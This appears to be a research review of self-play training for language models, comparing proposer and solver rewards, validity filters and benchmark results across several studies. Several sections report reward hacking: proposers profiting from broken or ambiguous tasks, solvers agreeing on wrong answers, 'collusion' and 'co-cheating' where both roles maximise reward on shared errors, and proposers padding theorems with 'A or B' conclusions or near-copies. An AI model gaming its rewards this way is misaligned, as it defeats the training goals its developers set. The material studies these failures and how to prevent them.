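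2. The interpreter runs the program and records the output. A filter discards the task if the run fails, if the program uses a package from a list of risky ones, or if a second run gives a different output.
3. The solver receives the task with one part missing. It has to predict the output, find an input that produces the output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.
4. The interpreter checks the answer.
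5. The training program updates the model on the rewards of both roles, with a separate baseline for each role in each kind of task.

Suppose the program adds up the squares of the even numbers in a list. For the input 1, 2, 3, 4, the output is 20. A solver that has to find an input could answer with the list 2, 4, which the interpreter also accepts because 4 + 16 = 20.

### Why the loop is not strictly zero-sum

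If the proposer always earned $1-s$, where $s$ is the solve rate, the two roles' average rewards would add up to 1, so any gain for one would be an equal loss for the other. But the proposer would then earn the full 1 for a task that the solver never gets right, which could be an impossible task or an ambiguous one. For example, if the proposer asks for a prime number and records 7,919 as the answer, a solver that gives any other prime is correct but doesn't match the recorded answer.

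Zhao and colleagues therefore give the proposer no reward for impossible tasks. This makes the loop a mixed-motive game, because both roles do worse when a task is impossible. The full reward also subtracts 0.5 from the solver for a wrong answer and 1 from either role for broken formatting, and one role's penalty is not added to the other's reward.

Excluding unsolved tasks also changes which difficulty earns the proposer the highest expected reward. If each of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the expected reward is $(1-p)-(1-p)^n$. With eight attempts, this peaks at 0.65 when $p$ is about 0.26, meaning the solver succeeds about once in four tries. Without the exclusion, the expected reward is highest at $p=0$.

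The exclusion does not stop the proposer from earning rewards for tasks whose answers the solver can only guess. If a program prints a random digit, each guess matches the recorded digit with probability 0.1, and the proposer's expected reward is $0.9-0.9^8\approx0.47$. The separate filter usually catches this program, because a second run prints a different digit nine times in ten.

### What Absolute Zero gained

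Zhao and colleagues tested the loop on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score is the average of the two subject averages.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, after | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

The best comparison model, trained on 57,000 collected mathematics problems, scored 48.6. The Coder model scored 1.8 points higher, but the comparison model started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, which reached only 46.8 when trained in the loop. Qwen's instruction-tuned version of that model scored 46.7. The loop did about as well as ordinary training with human data, which is notable for a method that uses none.

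Training the proposer accounts for little of this gain. When Zhao and colleagues trained the solver but only prompted the proposer, the ordinary model still scored 45.4, which kept 5.6 of the 7.0 points gained. When the proposer couldn't see earlier tasks, the score fell to 43.8, perhaps because the new tasks became less varied.

### Seven combinations of reward and filter

Absolute Zero combines a filter with rewards based on true answers, so its success does not show which of the two keeps training stable. Pu and colleagues varied the two separately while training Qwen3-4B-Base for up to 700 updates. The filter admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice, while turning the filter off admits anything in a readable format.

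The solver receives a reward either for matching the interpreter's output or for agreeing with its other answers to the same question. The proposer's reward is one minus the solve rate over eight attempts. An attempt counts as solved if it matches either the interpreter's output or an output that the proposer claimed.

In one set of runs, the solver predicts the output of Python programs. The other set uses a small artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, MAX(x, MUL(y, 2)) gives 8 when x is 3 and y is 4. The model has never seen this language, and every accepted expression outputs exactly one whole number. The table gives accuracy on held-out tasks.

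| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before training* | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
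| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, every run with the filter improved greatly and every run without it collapsed. Without the filter, even a solver rewarded for predicting true outputs failed, because some Python programs have no stable output. Their output can depend on the arbitrary order of a set, on how Python displays a decimal, or on something the program changes outside itself. Once such programs fill the training pool, matching the recorded output is mostly luck.

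An uninformative reward explains why the model stopped learning, but is a weaker explanation for why its score fell from 0.14 to almost zero. The proposer's reward may have contributed to the drop. Pu and colleagues give the proposer the full reward of 1 for a task that nobody solves, so without filtering it gets the most reward from broken tasks.

The artificial language cannot produce ambiguous outputs, so true-answer rewards stay meaningful there without a filter. The two unfiltered runs that rewarded the solver for true answers ended near their starting score, while the two that rewarded agreement collapsed well below it. Pu and colleagues regard the language as a built-in filter, which is reasonable, but it limits their claim that no reward is sufficient without one. Each score on this language comes from 150 questions, with a standard error of about 0.04, so the values from 0.50 to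 0.63 are hard to tell apart. The filter's benefit here is clear only for solvers rewarded for agreement.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes collapse as the study's default outcome when either the filter or the reward's tie to reality fails. In the Python results, though, the filter mattered more than the reward. With the filter on, a solver that was never rewarded for a true answer still improved from 0.14 to 0.67.

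### When wrong answers agree

For the agreement reward, the solver answers each question 16 times. If $k$ of the answers are identical, each of those $k$ earns $k/16$. Suppose five answers are correct and the other eleven are all different mistakes. The correct ones earn 0.31 each and the mistakes 0.06, so training favours the correct answer even though nobody has identified it. This works as long as correct calculations give the same answer and errors give many different ones, which is plausible for clear programs.

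Sixteen identical wrong answers, however, earn the maximum reward of 16/16. All the rewards are then equal, so the update is zero and training doesn't correct the error. In the unfiltered Python runs, the gap between average agreement and accuracy reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 updates, which means the model's answers to a task almost always matched and were almost never right.

Giving the proposer access to true outputs made this happen sooner, an effect Pu and colleagues call the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner, better-structured programs, and that the solver's answers to these converge more easily, whether or not they are correct.

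Another possible cause is that the rewards permit collusion. When all the solver's answers to a task are identical and wrong, the solver earns 1 for agreement and the proposer earns 1 because the solve rate is zero. Both roles therefore earn the maximum from a task that teaches a wrong answer. Absolute Zero's rule for unsolved tasks would remove the proposer's reward in this case, but Pu and colleagues did not test that rule.

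The paradox concerns only how fast the runs collapsed. Both Python runs ended near zero, and on the artificial language the run with the better-informed proposer ended higher, at 0.38 versus 0.18.

### A five per cent leak

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also included a fixed share of the rejected Python tasks in training. They used the agreement reward for the solver and the claimed outputs for the proposer.

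When 5 per cent of the rejected tasks got through, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out programs fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 when 20 per cent got through, but fell to 0.004 at 40 per cent.

This is probably partly because the two measures cover different tasks. The training gap includes the leaked programs, which may have no true output to match, while the held-out programs are all valid. The gap can therefore widen before the model gets worse at valid programs. Pu and colleagues suggest that continued practice on older tasks also protects the model, but they have no formal account of this.

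The average score across a broad mixture of tests revealed the problem even later. At a 40 per cent leak, the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, although the model had already lost nearly all ability to predict Python output.

Another run kept the filter strict for 150 updates and then introduced a 5 per cent leak. Accuracy was 0.481 at update 500, compared with 0.686 under the strict filter. Oddly, the late leak did much more damage than the same leak from the start. Single runs may vary too much to identify a safe level of leakage.

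A perfect filter prevented collapse, but the model still stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of proposed tasks entered the pool, and after about 440 updates the solver had learned all it could from old tasks.

### A check that needs cooperation

An interpreter that runs programs cannot check whether a question about the world has one clear answer, so *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) adds a cooperative check. The proposer receives an answer from a list of 50,000 taken from public question sets. It looks up related facts with a search engine and writes a question that should lead to that answer. A solver then receives the question and every document the proposer found, and has to reach the answer without searching. The contest begins only if the solver succeeds. The solver then makes five attempts at the question using only the search engine.

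If $u$ is the proposer's policy, $v$ the solver's, and $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the objective is

$$\min_u\max_v\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[r_{\text{search}}\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\bigl[r_{\text{documents}}\bigr]=1$$

The proposer is rewarded when the solver fails to answer a question by searching, but only if the solver can answer it when given the documents. By default, a separate 32-billion-parameter model checked the questions for the 7-billion-parameter players, although Lu and colleagues present the method as one model checking its own questions.

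Training both the proposer and the solver raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on seven question-answering benchmarks from 41.5 to 49.5. Training only the solver raised it to 44.2, and training only the proposer to 41.7. Training the proposer alongside the solver therefore helped much more than it did in Absolute Zero. When the proposer stayed fixed, the solver soon answered about 90 per cent of its questions and then began to get worse on two of the benchmarks.

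Removing the check eliminated nearly all the gain:

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General questions | Questions needing several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| Trained without the check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| With the check | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| With the check and 4 unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| With the check and 7 unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

The unrelated documents address a loophole. In one game, the proposer had to write a question whose answer was Otis Williams, a founder of the Motown group the Temptations. It wrote only "Temptations singer". The group has had many singers, but the proposer's documents featured Williams, so the question passed the check. A solver that searched freely also found David Ruffin and others, and the question didn't indicate which singer was the intended answer. Mixing in documents from other questions makes an ambiguous question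 like this less likely to pass, but with seven of them the checker became less reliable.

Even with the check in place, a small change to the reward ruined training. Invalid questions normally earn 0. When Lu and colleagues gave them −0.1 instead, the share of valid questions fell towards zero. The proposer's update formula has no baseline, so a reward of 0 leaves the model unchanged, while a penalty makes what it just wrote less likely but provides no information about what to write instead. The proposer's writing became more random, which produced more invalid questions and more penalties. Meanwhile, the solver's reward rose because it was practising on the same old questions.

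Results also depended on how long the program kept valid questions. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the average was 48.7 when the program emptied its store of valid questions every ten updates, compared with 44.4 when it reused them indefinitely. The questions had passed the same check in both cases.

### Valid tasks that teach little

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that tasks can become useless while remaining valid and solvable. They aimed to prove as many of 3,323 theorems in Lean as possible. For each theorem still unproved, the proposer writes an easier, related one. The solver tries each of the two eight times, and the Lean compiler checks the proofs. The proposer earns nothing if every attempt at its theorem fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 per cent in its batch. Otherwise it earns $1-s$, where $s$ is the fraction of attempts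 at its theorem that succeed.

With this reward alone, over 80 per cent of the proposed theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B", compared with under 10 per cent of the original theorems. Their conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the normal length. Proving one part is enough to prove the whole conclusion, so much of the difficulty may lie in finding the provable part rather than in any mathematics worth learning. The compiler still accepts these proofs because they are correct.

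Bailey and colleagues countered this by adding a third role, the Guide, a frozen copy of the model that scores each proposed theorem for clarity and for relevance to its target. They multiplied the proposer's reward by this score. With the Guide, the proposed theorems stayed close to the originals in length and form. The solver had fewer solvable tasks to train on but proved more of the target theorems.

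The Guide changed the tasks more than it improved the results. Curves fitted to the runs level off at 67.1 per cent of the targets with the Guide and 65.5 without it, and Bailey and colleagues treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. Showing the proposer the unproved theorem mattered more. When they removed both the theorem and the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets. A frozen proposer did better than that, but worse than a trained one without the Guide, because the solver soon mastered every task the frozen proposer wrote.

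The full method's fitted limit was 7 per cent higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family did with four tries per theorem. Some human judgement went into this result, because the researchers wrote the Guide's instructions after reading the flawed theorems from a long trial run.

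The solver's training rule also affects the proposer. With a common alternative rule, the solver began giving nearly the same answer on every attempt at a task, so it solved each task either every time or never. The proposer then received no reward and could not learn.

Generated tasks can also be less varied than they appear. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes training loops in which new tasks look different but exercise the same reasoning skills, or repeat the types of task in earlier batches.

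### Rewarding where a task moves the solver

Two tasks that the solver gets right half the time both earn 0.5 under the usual reward, even if only one of them trains a skill the designers want. *CompassPlay* replaces this reward with an estimate of the task's training value:

$$r=\cos(g_{\text{task}},g_{\text{ref}})=\frac{\langle g_{\text{task}},g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{task}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

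Here $g_{\text{task}}$ is the gradient of the solver's error on a correct solution to the proposed task, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the gradient of its error on reference problems. If the two gradients point in the same direction, a small training step on the task also reduces the error on the reference problems. The step has almost no effect on that error when the cosine is 0, and increases it when the cosine is negative. Tasks that the solver always or never solves still earn no such reward.

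The coding experiments used 32 mathematics problems with solutions as the reference, which the proposer never saw. The starting model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and the scores are averages over three coding and five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Absolute Zero's proposer reward | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| *CompassPlay* | 58.4 | 50.4 |

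Most of the gain again came from training the solver alone, though that row is a single run, while the last two rows each average three. CompassPlay's lead over Absolute Zero's reward is about 3.5 standard errors in coding and 1.5 in mathematics, so the mathematics result could be chance. Computing the gradients also takes time, and when both methods use 69 GPU-hours, the leads shrink to 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

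In Lean, the researchers had no outside reference, so they gave the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved and used the gradient of that proof as the reference. The easiest way to match this gradient was to propose the same theorem again. By round 75, near-copies made up 96 per cent of the eligible proposals, and many changed only the names. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a novelty factor, one minus the share of words in common, and copying fell below 0.5 per cent.

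With this correction, CompassPlay proved as many theorems in 93 rounds as training with the usual reward did in 150, using 40 per cent fewer GPU-hours. The difference in results was much smaller. After 150 rounds, CompassPlay had proved 2,031 theorems, compared with 2,010 for the usual reward, in one run of each method. Progress had become so slow by then that a lead of a few theorems corresponded to many rounds of training.

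### Does filtering matter more than reward design?

Pu and colleagues conclude that what enters training matters more than how the reward scores it. The evidence mostly supports this conclusion for tasks without a right answer. None of the rewards they tried made training on unfiltered Python tasks work, and Search Self-play gained almost nothing without its check. But a validity filter would let through the long "or" theorems and the renamed copies, and changes to the proposer's reward largely eliminated both.

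In *False Frontiers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a single loop to compare a filter with a change to the source of the proposer's reward. The proposer writes a question and an answer from a document, and the solver searches for the answer. If $k$ of the solver's five attempts match the recorded answer, the proposer earns $(5-k)/4$, or nothing when $k$ is 0 or 5.

When the recorded answer is wrong, the proposer earns 0 if none of the solver's attempts match it, but earns the maximum of 1 if one attempt makes the same mistake. The solver becomes more likely to make that mistake after training on earlier wrong answers from the same document. The rule against unsolved tasks can therefore reward shared errors. Chen and colleagues call this "co-cheating" and stress that the term implies no intent.

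To measure this, GPT-6 Astra checked saved answers against the documents, and its checks did not influence training. Over three rounds, the share of attempts that matched a wrong recorded answer rose from 0.4 to 6.1 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B and from 0.3 to 8.8 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B.

Their filter has the model answer each question three times with the document and three times without it. The question enters training only if the majority answer is the same both ways, and that answer replaces the recorded one. The other remedy, CrossFit, leaves the questions unchanged and divides the documents into two groups. It trains an extra solver on each group and bases the reward for a question on the solver that has never trained on the group containing that question's document.

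| | Shared errors, 4B | Shared errors, 9B | Benchmarks, 4B | Benchmarks, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 38.4 | 40.9 |
| Ordinary loop | 6.1% | 8.8% | 40.0 | 42.8 |
| With the filter | 5.7% | 7.2% | 40.7 | 43.6 |
| With CrossFit | 3.0% | 3.7% | 48.8 | 51.2 |

Adding the filter to CrossFit raised the benchmark averages by only another 0.3 points. Training a separate solver on the same documents did not reduce shared errors, which stayed at 6.4 and 8.7 per cent, so the benefit came from keeping the documents apart.

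This is strong evidence that the source of the reward can matter more than a filter, but the filter was weak. It relied on six answers from the same model, which can all contain the same mistake. A Python interpreter provides a check that is independent of the model's misconceptions. The benchmark gain also looks too large to come only from a drop of three to five percentage points in shared errors. A solver unfamiliar with a document may give a better estimate of how hard its questions are, which would also improve the choice of tasks.

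*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is another case where valid tasks were not enough. The model writes and solves planning problems, and optimisation software checks whether each has a best solution. An invalid problem earns nothing, and a valid one earns more if its constraints interact in ways that require reasoning. Replacing this graded reward with a yes-or-no one lowered performance.

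A reliable validity filter therefore seems necessary wherever tasks can be ambiguous, but it is not sufficient for continued learning. Whether a check acts as a filter or as part of the reward also depends partly on implementation. Absolute Zero gives the proposer zero reward for unsolved tasks, which works like a filter on what it learns from, and Bailey and colleagues could have used the Guide's score to reject theorems instead of reducing the reward. Repeating Pu and colleagues' unfiltered runs with no reward for unsolved tasks, and running the Guide only as a filter, would make the comparison fairer.
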